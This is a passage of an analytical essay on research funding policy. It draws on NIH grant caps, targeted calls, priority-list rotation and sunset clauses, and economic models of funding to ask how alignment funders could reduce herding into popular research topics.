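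Both studies also compare different researchers, not the same researcher with and without a third grant. Wahls estimates that about 80% of the money in third grants is unproductive compared with what unfunded applicants could do with it. This assumes that the applicants NIH turned down would do as well as those it chose. They probably wouldn't, but they could do much worse and still match the output of a third grant. If a third R01 adds one paper and a first adds five, a newcomer only has to be a fifth as productive as the average winner of a first grant. A more serious weakness is that papers and citations are poor measures of rare, important discoveries, which are much of the reason for funding research.

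### Objections and withdrawal

Researchers spent the next four weeks debating which grants should count and how many points each should be worth, according to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB). The American Thoracic Society's *NIH Scraps Controversial Grant Cap* (2017) lists concerns about training grants, collaborative projects and peer review. If leading a training programme or joining a shared project used up points, senior scientists would have a reason to avoid both.

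Wahls objected that the limit was too weak. Only about one in five investigators with more than $1 million a year held more than three project grants, so a limit of three would not have affected the rest. In Lauer and Roychowdhury's figures for 2020, 59% of the best-funded 1% of investigators held three grants or fewer, and 20% held just one. These comparisons are a fair criticism of any limit that simply counts grants, but they are a little unfair to the index, because it gave large grants extra points and some of these investigators might have exceeded 21 points.

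NIH dropped the plan on 8 June, five weeks after announcing it. "We didn't have sufficient confidence in it," Collins told reporters, according to Kwon's *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized*. Wahls thinks the more likely reason is that a few powerful, well-funded scientists campaigned against the plan while its supporters assumed it would go ahead. Supporters organised a petition only after NIH had cancelled the plan.

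Both accounts could be true. The people who stood to lose were easy to identify. At UC San Diego, a vice chancellor arranged to send department heads reports on investigators with three or more NIH awards, so that they could plan for the effects. Nobody could have made a similar list of the researchers who would win the 1,600 new awards.

NIH replaced the limit with a promise of money for early- and mid-career researchers, starting at $210 million and rising to $1.1 billion over five years. By December it had changed this plan too, aiming the money at researchers of any age who were struggling to keep their laboratories open, as The Scientist's *NIH Revises Funding Strategy for Young Researchers* reported.

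Lauer and Roychowdhury found that funding became slightly less concentrated between 2017 and 2020, and that the balance between career stages stabilised. There was no cap, but NIH's budget was also growing, so it is hard to say how much the new programme contributed. According to *Gender, Racial, and Ethnic and Inequities in Receipt of Multiple National Institutes*, the share of investigators with three or more grants rose from 3.7% in 1991 to 11.3% in 2020. It was still 10.7% in 2025.

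### The 2026 proposal

NIH returned to the idea in June 2026 with a simpler rule. Its *Request for Information* (2026) proposed limiting each person to leading two, three or four research project grants at once. A jointly led grant would count in full for each leader.

| Cap | Investigators above it in 2025 | Money freed | Additional grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grants | 1.2% | $1.28 billion | 1,900 |
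| Three grants | 3.6% | $2.04 billion | 3,020 |
| Two grants | 10.7% | $3.53 billion | 5,230 |

Researchers above the cap would give up one grant each time they renewed another, and could not start a new one until they had room for it under the cap. NIH could instead require everyone to comply within a year. Under either plan, a university could end the surplus grant early or ask NIH to let someone else lead it. NIH gives the example of a researcher with four grants who passes one to an assistant professor doing similar work. This avoids disrupting the project but frees no money for other projects, so the sums in the table are too high if many grants are transferred this way.

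NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* summarises nearly 3,300 responses. About 40% opposed the proposal, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it. Only half of the opponents said they wanted no cap, and a third preferred a cap of four. Roughly a fifth of all respondents wanted no cap. NIH cautions that respondents chose to take part and are not a representative sample.

People on both sides expected researchers to get around a cap. Investigators could hand over the formal lead of a project while still controlling it, or combine their work into fewer, larger grants. In *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Donna Ginther, who has studied team size and scientific careers, says a cap would speed up a shift towards NIH's grants for large research centres. NIH's list of grants that would count towards the cap omits the main types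 of centre grant. Combining work into larger grants may also be getting easier, because NIH (2026) has introduced a grant type, the RP1, that gives applicants more choice over a project's size, length and budget.

Respondents also feared that a cap would harm collaboration. If a shared grant counts toward a limit of two or three grants, an established researcher has less reason to share the lead with a junior colleague, so the cap could hurt some of the junior researchers it is meant to help.

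About 750 respondents suggested capping dollars instead of grants, which would remove the advantage of combining projects. But a dollar cap would bring back the problem NIH tried to avoid in 2017, that research costs more in some fields than in others. About 700 wanted shared grants to count only partially, and about 670 wanted to exempt small grants. FASEB (2026), a federation of biological research societies, supported a cap of three on condition that NIH weight grants by type and count shared ones fractionally. Those conditions would recreate much of the 2017 points system, including the arguments over how many points each grant deserves.

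A cap also doesn't change the reasons researchers collect grants. Ginther pointed out that medical school researchers often have to raise much of their own salary. Lauer had "mixed feelings" about the revival. He agreed that spreading the money made sense but said that a cap "fails to address the root problems."

NIH had not announced a decision by early December 2026. In its summary of the responses, NIH said only that it was considering the comments and would share more information later.

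### A limit on applications

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications per lead investigator per calendar year, counting new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. NIH (2025) said AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain its review system. The agency expected the limit to affect relatively few people.

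The limit covers only people who lead a project, alone or jointly. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that a researcher can be a co-investigator or mentor on any number of other applications. Someone who wants to submit a seventh application could ask a colleague to lead it. Respondents saw the same loophole in the proposed cap on grants.

Limiting each researcher to six applications saves reviewers' time but does little to spread money, since a researcher could still win all six grants. An alignment funder short of grantmakers might want a similar limit as AI makes proposals easier to write. Coefficient Giving's 300-word first stage already helped save reviewers' time. But a strict limit could make herding worse if applicants dropped their unusual ideas first and kept the ones that matched the funder's favourite topics.

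### The fixed share for AIDS research

The NIH's closest precedent for a rule about topics is its former allocation for AIDS. From the early 1990s, it reserved about 10% of its budget for AIDS research, by informal agreement rather than by law. This minimum came to about $3 billion a year by 2015.

The floor protected AIDS research from yearly competition with other diseases. But because it was a percentage of NIH's budget, every extra $1 billion in that budget brought AIDS research another $100 million, whether or not there were more good projects to fund. Meanwhile, the original case for the floor had weakened because drugs had made HIV manageable for people who could get treatment. Advocates for other diseases argued that the share was out of proportion to the harm AIDS was causing. Some of the projects funded as AIDS research had only a loose connection to AIDS.

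In August 2015, NIH published guidelines that sorted AIDS research into high, medium and low priority and stopped low-priority projects from using AIDS money. That December, NIH director Francis Collins announced that the agency would no longer reserve 10% of its budget for AIDS research. AIDS funding stayed near $3 billion for several years while the total budget grew, so its share fell gradually.

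A percentage floor could go out of date much faster in alignment. If Coefficient had reserved 10% of its giving for one neglected topic, the reserved amount would have risen from about $41 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, by Manifund's figures. Grantmakers responsible for a small topic would be tempted to stretch its definition to spend the extra money, as happened with AIDS. A floor set in dollars would avoid the automatic increase.

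### What carries over to topic caps

The evasion that respondents expected at the NIH is the finding most directly relevant to alignment grantmaking. They expected people to get around the limit by passing grants to new leaders, even though this requires a willing colleague and NIH's approval. Getting around a priority list could be easier, since changing a project's topic may take only a few different words in the proposal.

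The dispute over what to count also matters for alignment. Counting grants would be almost useless there, because Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution would count the same as a $50,000 grant to a student. A dollar cap on each topic avoids this problem but restricts expensive topics sooner than cheap ones. Experiments on large models cost far more than theoretical work, so capping every topic at the same percentage of funding would allow many theorists and few experimental teams. A funder would need different caps for topics with different costs.

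NIH's figures on returns do not transfer to caps on topics. They reflect the limited time of one investigator, whereas a topic can grow by adding people, so its returns could start to fall at any level of spending. NIH's method would not help an alignment funder find that level. The relative citation ratio adjusts for differences between fields, which removes much of the information a funder would need to compare topics. Unadjusted citation counts are no better, because a crowded topic has more people to cite each other's papers.

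NIH can also easily spend any money it frees, because it turns down about three-quarters of applicants each year. An alignment funder that caps a popular topic may first have to find people to work on other topics.

Resistance to a cap in alignment grantmaking would probably be less public than it was at NIH. A private funder can adopt a cap without public consultation, and grantees who get most of their income from that funder may not want to criticise it openly. They could still object in private, and organisations working on the most popular topics are likely to have the closest contact with grantmakers. As at NIH, the people who would benefit from a cap may not yet know it, so the funder would hear mostly from those who stand to lose funding.

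## Priority lists that rotate on a schedule

A priority list influences what researchers choose to propose, whereas a topic cap restricts spending after they have chosen. A funder that replaces its listed topics on fixed dates can stop the same topics from being favoured in every call. Whether this brings people into neglected topics depends largely on how long they take to switch topics.

### How long a newcomer needs

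Suppose a funder lists a topic for two years, and applying and waiting for a decision takes six months. Someone who already works on the topic has 18 months in which to start an application and still get a decision before the topic comes off the list. A researcher who knows little about the topic might need a year to learn it, which leaves six months to start an application, even if they read the list on the first day.

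Putting a topic on the priority list for a short time mostly benefits people who already work on it. That is fine if the funder wants to give them more money, but it does little to draw new people into the topic.

Keeping topics on the list for longer, or giving notice before adding them, would help newcomers. The table shows how much time a newcomer has to apply under each combination of listing length and notice, still assuming a year of retraining and six months for the application and decision.

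| Time on the list | No notice | Six months' notice | A year's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | None | 6 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 4 years | 30 months | 36 months | 42 months |

Six months is a cautious estimate of how long an application takes. The target times in Coefficient's 2025 technical call add up to roughly ten weeks, and the Challenge Fund stages described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* add up to eight to ten weeks. With a ten-week process, the newcomer would have almost ten months instead of six. But funders that accept applications only on certain dates give newcomers less time than the table shows. If a two-year listing has one deadline at the start and another a year later, somebody who takes 13 months to retrain misses both.

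A doctorate usually takes three or four years in Britain and five or more in the United States, so if a student picks a topic because it has just joined a two-year list, the topic will come off the list long before the student finishes. The student can't easily switch by then, because a supervisor and half a thesis are already committed to the topic. A funder that rotates its list should let doctoral grants run to their end even after their topics come off it.

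The start of a doctorate is a relatively easy time to change fields, but doing so is still associated with a lower chance of admission. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 doctoral applications to a large research university and measured how far each applicant's intended programme was from their previous degree. After controlling for academic and demographic differences, it found that the average move was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, or 0.8 percentage points. This is a modest penalty for changing discipline, which is usually a bigger step than changing topic within alignment.

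Funders can also pay for the retraining year. Coefficient Giving has a separate career development programme that covers independent study and periods of transition. Such funding, along with early notice of a new topic, would let people prepare without first winning a research grant on a subject they don't yet know.

Short listings also cause problems for the funder. Coefficient Giving expected projects under its 2025 call to last between six months and two years. If the first grants start three months after a topic joins a two-year list, the longest projects will still be running when the topic leaves, and the funder will have to choose a replacement topic without seeing their results.

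Longer listings solve these problems but may be too slow for the field. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that many employees of the leading AI companies expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. A funder that shares this view would gain little from a four-year listing, or from people who need a year to retrain. It would do better to look for researchers who can start on a neglected topic within weeks.

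### What it costs to move scientists

The best evidence on whether researchers will change topics for money comes from the NIH. Most of its applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls that set aside money for specified topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these calls to estimate how much funding it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

Myers started with roughly 140,000 scientists who could have applied. An algorithm scored how similar the text of each scientist's publications was to the objectives of each call. This produced more than 20 million pairings of a scientist and a call, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer. The ratio of these two effects gives the extra money needed to make up for a call being further from a scientist's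 past work.

Scientists also consider how many rivals they will face, but nobody records those expectations, so Myers estimated them. The estimate starts with each scientist's chance of applying to a call, predicted from the call's features and its similarity to the scientist's work. Myers then added up the chances of all the other scientists to get the number of rivals each would expect.

Scientists required four times the expected funding to switch to a project one standard deviation less similar to their own work. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a very similar next project, while a trial there of a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus would be about one standard deviation less similar. The abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The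 elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra funding required at $1 million a year.

Expected funding is the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can quadruple it without quadrupling the size of its grants. If the usual route offers a 10% chance of $500,000, a call that offers a 20% chance of $1 million gives an applicant four times the expected funding. A funder with plenty of money and few applicants can raise the odds more easily than the NIH can.

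Even so, money has much less influence than familiarity on whether scientists apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. The NIH doesn't use award size to overcome this. Myers found that targeted grants were about 9% larger in their first year than open grants in similar areas, or about 22% larger than open grants to the same scientist. Premiums of this size probably attract people who were close to the topic anyway.

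The price may reflect scientists' dislike of the targeted topics as well as the difficulty of moving to them. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps," areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. Scientists might avoid such areas because they think the problems are dull or hopeless, and Myers acknowledges that a general dislike of the targeted topics could distort the estimate. This makes little practical difference to a funder trying to fill gaps, which has to overcome both the dislike and the unfamiliarity.

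Myers concludes that the scientists who pursue grants from targeted calls may still be productive enough to more than offset the extra expense. The 2018 abstract made a weaker claim, describing the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as "quite similar." The effect on research direction may not last, however. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), a summary of the earlier version, reports that many researchers returned to their previous interests once the award ended.

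The fourfold figure probably overstates the cost of moving between neighbouring alignment topics. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas a team moving from benchmarks to tests of oversight can often keep its programming tools and rent the same computers. NIH applicants could also ignore a targeted call and apply through the open competition. Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding if Coefficient stops favouring their topic, so they are likely to respond more strongly to its priority list.

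But the alignment field has few people close to any new topic. One per cent of Myers's potential applicants is 1,400 scientists. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety in total, and a Coefficient grantmaker thought this was too low. Even if the true number is three times as high, the closest 1% is about 40 people. A funder that lists a neglected topic will have to attract people from outside the field or persuade insiders to move further from their current topics than most NIH applicants did.

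Researchers who change areas tend to move to ones close to their own. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) compares high-energy physicists' moves between research areas with the pattern of moves that would have required the least new learning. The two roughly match. The calculation assumes that everyone in an area is equally able to leave it, but in practice the people who find it easiest move first, and each further group costs more to attract.

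There is a reason to list topics close to the crowded ones, since researchers can move to them more easily. A funder that wants fewer people building tests of what models can do could list tests of whether developers can keep control of an uncooperative model, which require many of the same skills. But a list made only this way would never include topics such as agent foundations, which have few closely related fields. For those, recruiting individuals is probably cheaper than raising the prize for everyone.

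### Setting the schedule

How long a topic stays on the list depends on how many topics the funder replaces and how often. If a list has 21 topics and the funder replaces seven each year, each topic stays for three years. Replacing all 21 every third year also gives each topic three years, but it is much worse for newcomers because places open only once every three years.

If the whole list changes together, someone who needs 18 months to retrain, apply and get an answer can choose any topic in the first half of the cycle but none in the second half, because every topic will leave the list before they get an answer. If a third of the list changes each year, the newest third always has at least two years left, so even someone who becomes interested in alignment at a bad point in the cycle has seven topics to choose from.

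Staggering also limits the damage from a bad choice. If the funder misjudges which problems will matter, only a third of its list is wrong, and it can correct the list a year later.

A year's notice would put newcomers level with people already working on a topic, as the table shows, but the funder would have to choose the topic a year earlier, with less information. Some benchmarks from Coefficient's 2023 call were near saturation within about two years, so a topic can lose much of its value in a year. The funder could announce a topic as provisional, but that would weaken the promise that makes people willing to retrain. Announcing in advance that a topic will leave the list carries less risk. It lets groups plan, though it may also bring a rush of half-ready proposals, which the funder should judge by its normal standard.

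Rotation may achieve little if the same people always choose the replacements. Coefficient Giving drew up its 2025 list with its technical advisers, and a second list from the same group could easily replace one familiar topic with another. The funder could reserve a few places for topics chosen by outsiders, or for topics that receive the least money from all funders combined. The second option requires a count of spending by topic, which nobody has published for 2025 or 2026. That option would also bring in some topics that are neglected for good reason, so someone would need the power to reject them.

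Outsiders also put pressure on funders. Members of Congress often ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, and Myers cites evidence that these diseases frequently appear in targeted calls and that lobbying by patient groups prompts many of the requests. Agency staff can limit the effect by broadening the call. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the resulting call covered countermeasures against a wide range of pathogens. An alignment funder does not answer to Congress, but research groups that depend on a topic would have good reason to argue for its return.

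The last choice is whether to accept applications on topics outside the list. NIH applicants can always use the open competition, and Myers notes that those who fail in a targeted call can revise their proposal and submit it there. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas but gave priority to work within them. The UK AI Security Institute also welcomes other topics in its Challenge Fund.

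An open route, which accepts proposals on unlisted topics, makes rotation much less harsh. A topic that leaves the list loses its advantage but stays eligible, so a strong group can continue its work. The funder also hears about ideas that it didn't think to list. The list's remaining influence depends on the size of the advantage. It has little influence if unlisted proposals compete on equal terms for the same money, but if the funder reserves only 5% for them, removing a topic nearly ends its funding from that source. Setting aside a stated share for each route would at least let applicants see how large the advantage is.

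### Rotating the people who choose

Some agencies rotate their priorities by replacing staff. DARPA, the US defence research agency, hires programme managers for limited terms, usually three to five years. A manager proposes a programme with a definite technical goal, gets the director's approval, writes the call for proposals, and chooses the teams. When the manager leaves, a colleague or successor takes over unfinished work, and the successor brings ideas for new programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the US energy agency ARPA-E use versions of this model.

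An agency whose managers serve fixed terms doesn't have to set a date for dropping a topic, because interest in it fades when the manager who championed it leaves. The changes are also staggered, since managers arrive at different times. With 100 managers on four-year terms, about 25 would leave each year. Researchers know when a manager's term is likely to end but not what the successor will favour, so this kind of rotation gives them less notice than a published schedule. Managers may also prefer goals they can reach before they leave.

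Fixed terms would address the bias towards familiar areas in Coefficient's 2025 list, because new evaluators would know different areas. They would also make staffing harder for a funder that already has trouble hiring. If Coefficient had eight grantmakers on four-year terms, it would need to replace two a year, each of whom might otherwise direct $30 million or more. It would lose their private knowledge of grantees too. Newcomers can learn the job fairly quickly, though. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser named four colleagues, hired around the end of their studies, who had moved large sums and contributed to their team's strategy within 18 months.

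An easier option is to rotate the people who judge applications while keeping the permanent staff, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. A commenter who has sometimes served as one of its evaluators described them as temporary hires who investigate for a month or two and then recommend grants. However, Muehlhauser believed that almost all of the fund's grants respond to applications, so changing the evaluators doesn't change what people hear the funder wants. Coefficient could get part of the benefit of rotation by having a different grantmaker, or a visiting researcher, draft each section of its next call.

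### What alignment funders have done

Alignment funders often change their priorities, but none of the major ones appears to have published a schedule for doing so. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation, a smaller funder, gave more specific descriptions of the areas it wanted to fund that year and announced a new track for early-career researchers, but it did not commit to another update.

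Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is the closest example to a dated list. It sets out priorities for 2026 and describes them as guidance on suitable projects "for this year." Its three parts cover understanding and forecasting misalignment, measurements and remedies that hold up in new conditions, and oversight of systems that exceed human abilities or interact with each other. Schmidt Sciences also accepts proposals that don't exactly match any of its questions, if they serve the same scientific aim. Applicants can see how long the list is meant to last, but not whether a new one will follow or how much of the old one it will keep.

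Several other changes had no advance date that applicants could plan around. The request for proposals that Coefficient Giving closed to free staff for active grantmaking was almost certainly its call on AI governance (the study of laws, policies and institutions for managing AI), not its technical call. Coefficient closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 and gave the same reason. It had hoped to accept enquiries indefinitely but had warned that it might need to pause if it was short of staff. It expects to open more governance calls but has not decided when.

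In a second call, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving offered grants of $100,000 to $1 million and promised to accept proposals until at least 30 January 2026. It stopped accepting them on 7 February, and eighteen days later it announced that it was winding down the whole forecasting fund. It continued to evaluate the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer than planned.

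The UK AI Security Institute changed its plans for an entire programme, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. The first round received more than 800 applications. When the institute announced the winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it said that applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. Later, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

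These decisions closed or postponed calls rather than replacing the topics in a continuing call. They may have been good decisions. Searching for founders could fill more gaps in AI governance than waiting for applications, and a funder that learns something important shouldn't have to wait until its list expires to act on it.

But unscheduled changes do little to encourage the long preparation that neglected topics need. A mathematician who spent the first half of 2026 learning about alignment for the institute's summer round would have had to find another funder. Next time, that person might wait for a call to open before preparing, and by then only people already working on the topic would be ready. A published schedule has the same weakness if applicants doubt that the funder will keep to it. Setting the money aside in advance, as the NIH does for targeted calls, would make the schedule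 more believable.

A funder can follow a schedule and still react to events. It might replace a third of its list each year and keep a separate sum for urgent topics, which it could add at any time. Adding a topic early doesn't let down people preparing for other topics, provided the money doesn't come from those already listed. Removing a topic early should require a stronger reason, because it breaks the schedule's promise to people who were preparing for that topic.

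### Does rotation just create new fashions?

Rotation could make herding worse. If researchers follow the dominant funder's list, each new list may start a fashion that they drop when the next one appears. Each topic would get a burst of first papers and few of the slower projects that build on them. Rotation would also favor researchers who are good at writing proposals in the latest vocabulary over those who had spent years on one problem and would have to keep justifying themselves.

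The NIH evidence supports only part of this worry. Researchers who returned to their old interests after a targeted grant had treated the new topic as a temporary job. But the large herds that the objection predicts didn't form. Most scientists ignored most calls, and competition put off those who considered applying. In the version that Dinerstein summarises, each additional expected rival reduced an award's appeal as much as cutting it by about $80,000 would. Applicants are therefore somewhat less likely to crowd into a fashionable topic if they can see that others are doing so. Funders could help by publishing the number of first-stage enquiries on each topic while a call is still open.

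Fashions are a greater danger in alignment, where one funder has so much of the money and many researchers could switch quickly between neighbouring topics. Changing the list a few topics at a time would reduce the danger because the whole field's priorities wouldn't change at once. It wouldn't keep researchers on a topic after it leaves the list, which takes either long listings or a funding route open to unlisted topics, with enough money for good groups to continue.

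Announcing topics long in advance helps serious newcomers prepare, but it is less useful than it first seems because everyone gets the same signal at the same time. If 200 people spend a year retraining for a topic on which the funder plans to make ten grants, most of that retraining is wasted for the field unless they find other support. The funder should therefore announce roughly how much it will spend on the topic and how many grants it expects to make, along with the topic's name.

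The most promising reply is to list problems instead of methods. Schmidt Sciences phrases its priorities as questions. One is how measurement can remain informative when models change their behaviour because they are being evaluated. An interpretability team could look for signs inside the model that it recognises a test, a benchmark team could build tests that are harder to recognise, and a theorist could work out what any test can establish about a model that is trying to pass it. All three could apply with the methods they already use, and the question would still matter if one of those methods failed.

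Coefficient's 2025 list mixed problems and methods. "Reward hacking of human oversight," where a model tricks the people rating it into giving undeserved high scores, is a problem that researchers could study in several ways. "Activation monitoring," which uses a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions, is a method. If activation monitoring leaves the list, specialists in it lose their advantage even if they could help with half of the remaining problems. A funder that keeps the same problems on its list for three or four years can still drop a failing method at any time by no longer choosing proposals that use it.

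A list of problems can still allow herding. If most researchers already favour one method, they can apply it to every problem on the list, so a portfolio that covers many problems may depend on a single technique. A broad enough question will also admit almost any proposal, which lets the funder keep making the same kinds of grants under new headings. To prevent this, the funder could record the problem and method of each grant and check both totals before choosing the next year's replacements.

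## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews for funded topics

Taking a topic off a priority list affects new applicants, but established grantees may keep renewing their grants for years. A sunset clause sets an end date for those renewals too.

### What the default changes

Under a scheduled review, a topic keeps its funding unless someone persuades the funder to end it, while a sunset clause puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to keep the topic. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear and somebody has time to look at it, so they differ in doubtful cases. Suppose a funder reviews ten topics and finds three clearly worth keeping, three clearly not, and four that it can't decide about. It would keep seven under scheduled review and three under a sunset clause.

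The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Wrongly ending support for a crowded topic may do little lasting damage, because other funders and the AI companies will keep some of the work going. A neglected topic with a dozen specialists and one funder is more fragile, since the specialists may take other jobs and never return. A funder worried about herding could therefore put sunset clauses on its largest topics and scheduled reviews on its smallest.

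American states have used sunset clauses since the 1970s, mostly for government agencies. In Texas, an agency closes on a date set by law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), reviewers start by asking whether the state still needs the agency, whereas other oversight bodies check its finances or its compliance with the law. The commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?* counts 42 agencies that Texas has abolished completely since 1977 and 53 more whose functions it partly merged or moved elsewhere. If the commission had always done about 22 reviews every two years, as it does now, roughly 8% of them would have led to complete abolition. A rate that low could mean that most agencies deserved to continue or that the reviewers were lenient.

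An end date may also make it easier to start funding a topic. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that statutes with sunset provisions are more likely to pass. A foundation doesn't have to strike bargains between parties as legislators do, but senior staff who fear getting stuck with an unfamiliar topic might agree more readily to fund it for three years.

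### When to stop

Renewing a topic means preferring it to the best other use of the money. Let v be the expected value of the research done in the next term, i the expected value of what the funder would learn from it, and a the value of spending the same money elsewhere. The funder should continue if

v + i > a.

Past spending affects this inequality only through its lasting results, such as trained people and working software, which raise v.

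Suppose the money would produce 10 units of value elsewhere in each term. The topic has a 20% chance of being worth 25 units a term and an 80% chance of being worth 3.75, so its expected value is 8 units a term. If another term would reveal nothing about the topic's value, the funder should stop. If it would reveal which kind of topic it is, the funder has a 20% chance of gaining an extra 15 units in every later term. With one later term, the expected gain from this information, i, is 3, which brings the total to 11, so the funder should continue. With no later term, i is zero and the funder should stop. A funder that is unsure whether there will be a later term should continue if it thinks the chance is above two-thirds, since 8 + (2/3 × 3) = 10.

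The funder can sometimes get the information for less money. Two groups might reveal as much about a doubtful topic as ten would, so the funder could continue the topic at a fifth of its former size.

### How repeated reviews lose good topics

Reviewers' mistakes add up over several reviews. Suppose a funder supports 20 topics, 5 of which have lasting value. Each review passes 80% of the valuable topics and 30% of the others. The table shows how many remain on average if the funder drops every topic that fails and each review is independent of the earlier ones.

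| Reviews so far | Valuable topics left | Other topics left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 |
| One | 4 | 4.5 |
| Two | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Three | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The first review removes 10.5 poor topics for every valuable one, but the third removes only about 1.5, because few poor topics are left. By then about half of the valuable topics are gone.

The problem arises partly because the funder looks only at the latest result. A topic that passes two reviews and fails the third still has a 40% chance of being valuable, compared with 25% for a topic that nobody has reviewed. If the funder ended a topic only after its second failure, three reviews would leave 4.5 valuable topics and 3.2 others, which is more valuable topics and fewer others than a single strict review would leave. However, all 20 topics would get a second term, so the funder would support poor ones for longer.

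Real reviews are seldom independent. If the same people apply the same standard every time, they will tend to pass the same topics again. This saves some good topics, but later reviews catch fewer bad ones.

Early reviews are hardest on theory that matures slowly. Suppose two of the five valuable topics are mathematical theories that produce few results for years, so they pass at the same 30% rate as the poor topics. One review then keeps 3 valuable topics instead of 4. If the theories still look weak at later reviews, three reviews keep only 1.6 valuable topics, almost none of them theory.

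Science in general has such delays. According to LSE Blogs' *Bias against novelty in science*, moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be among the most cited only when researchers counted citations over at least nine years, rather than the standard two or three. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, was 18% lower than for comparable papers. Alignment researchers share results faster than most scientists, so nine years is probably too long to assume for them. Still, it may be impossible to show that a theory of how future systems will behave is useful until those systems exist.

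### Why researchers may not believe the date

A sunset clause changes what researchers plan only if they expect the funder to keep to it. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why researchers may have good reason to doubt that the funder will. The paper is about banks and entrepreneurs, but much of its reasoning also applies to grants.

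Suppose an applicant proposes a project that is supposed to take one stage and cost $1 million, but knows it will really take two stages. The funder can't tell. When the first stage ends there are no results, but another $1 million would produce research that the funder values at $1.3 million. The funder would never have agreed to pay $2 million for this research. But now it can either pay $1 million for something worth $1.3 million or get nothing, so it pays, as the applicant could predict from the start.

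The funder ignored past spending and compared the next stage with the alternatives, as the stopping rule requires, so it did not commit the sunk-cost fallacy. Economists call the problem in this story a soft budget constraint. János Kornai used the idea to explain why socialist firms that expected the state to cover their losses paid so little attention to profit.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat to stop funding a project becomes believable when capital is spread among several lenders. The first lender has to bring in a second to pay for the next stage and share the proceeds, so it has less reason to supervise the project closely. Weaker supervision reduces what the second stage is worth, say from $1.3 million to $0.9 million, so nobody will pay for it. Applicants with slow, poor projects expect this and don't apply.

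Slow but excellent projects also lose their funding, so capable applicants switch to quick projects of moderate value. In the model, an economy can settle into either pattern. The pattern with large lenders and long projects is better overall, even though those lenders lose money on some poor projects.

Coefficient resembles the single large lender, because it often pays for both a grantee's first grant and the next. It also aims to benefit the world rather than make a profit, which Dewatripont and Maskin argue widens the gap between one lender and many. But applicants in their model know which projects are slow, while alignment researchers often don't, and a threat to end funding can't deter people from proposing a poor project they believe is good.

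A private foundation can waive its own rules at any time. Even in Texas, the legislature can change an agency's end date in any session. Missouri's statute, published by FindLaw, bars spending on a programme after its authorisation ends and requires every renewal to set a new end date within 12 years. A foundation could copy both provisions and promise the following year's money to another topic, so that an extension would take money from identifiable people. Ending one topic on time would probably do more than any wording to convince researchers that the dates are firm. But the more firmly they believe in the date, the more they will avoid slow work.

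### Room for early failure

Some will also avoid risky work. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) models a choice between a familiar method with a known chance of success and a new method that looks worse at first but may prove better.

Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time, while a new one has a 43% chance of success in the first period and, if it works then, a 70% chance in the second. A researcher who can return to the familiar method after a failure expects 1.02 successes over the two periods by trying the new method first, and 1.00 by staying with the familiar one. If the funder withdraws all support after a first failure, the figures fall to 0.73 and 0.75, and the researcher does better with the familiar method.

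In Manso's full model the researcher may also prefer to do no work at all, so the funder has to design the rewards. The best contract for trying new methods tolerates early failure, and sometimes even rewards it, while paying well for later success. It pays more for failure followed by success than for success followed by failure. A series of short contracts can't achieve this as cheaply, because rewarding immediate success favours the familiar method and rewarding immediate failure favours doing nothing. When the new method takes the researcher much more effort than the familiar one, short contracts don't work at all.

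A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso supports the main idea. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try something different, such as another location (*Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). They explored more when the pay scheme allowed for early failure and rewarded long-term success. Participants faced the same temptation as researchers to stick with what already worked, though running a lemonade stand is very different from a research career.

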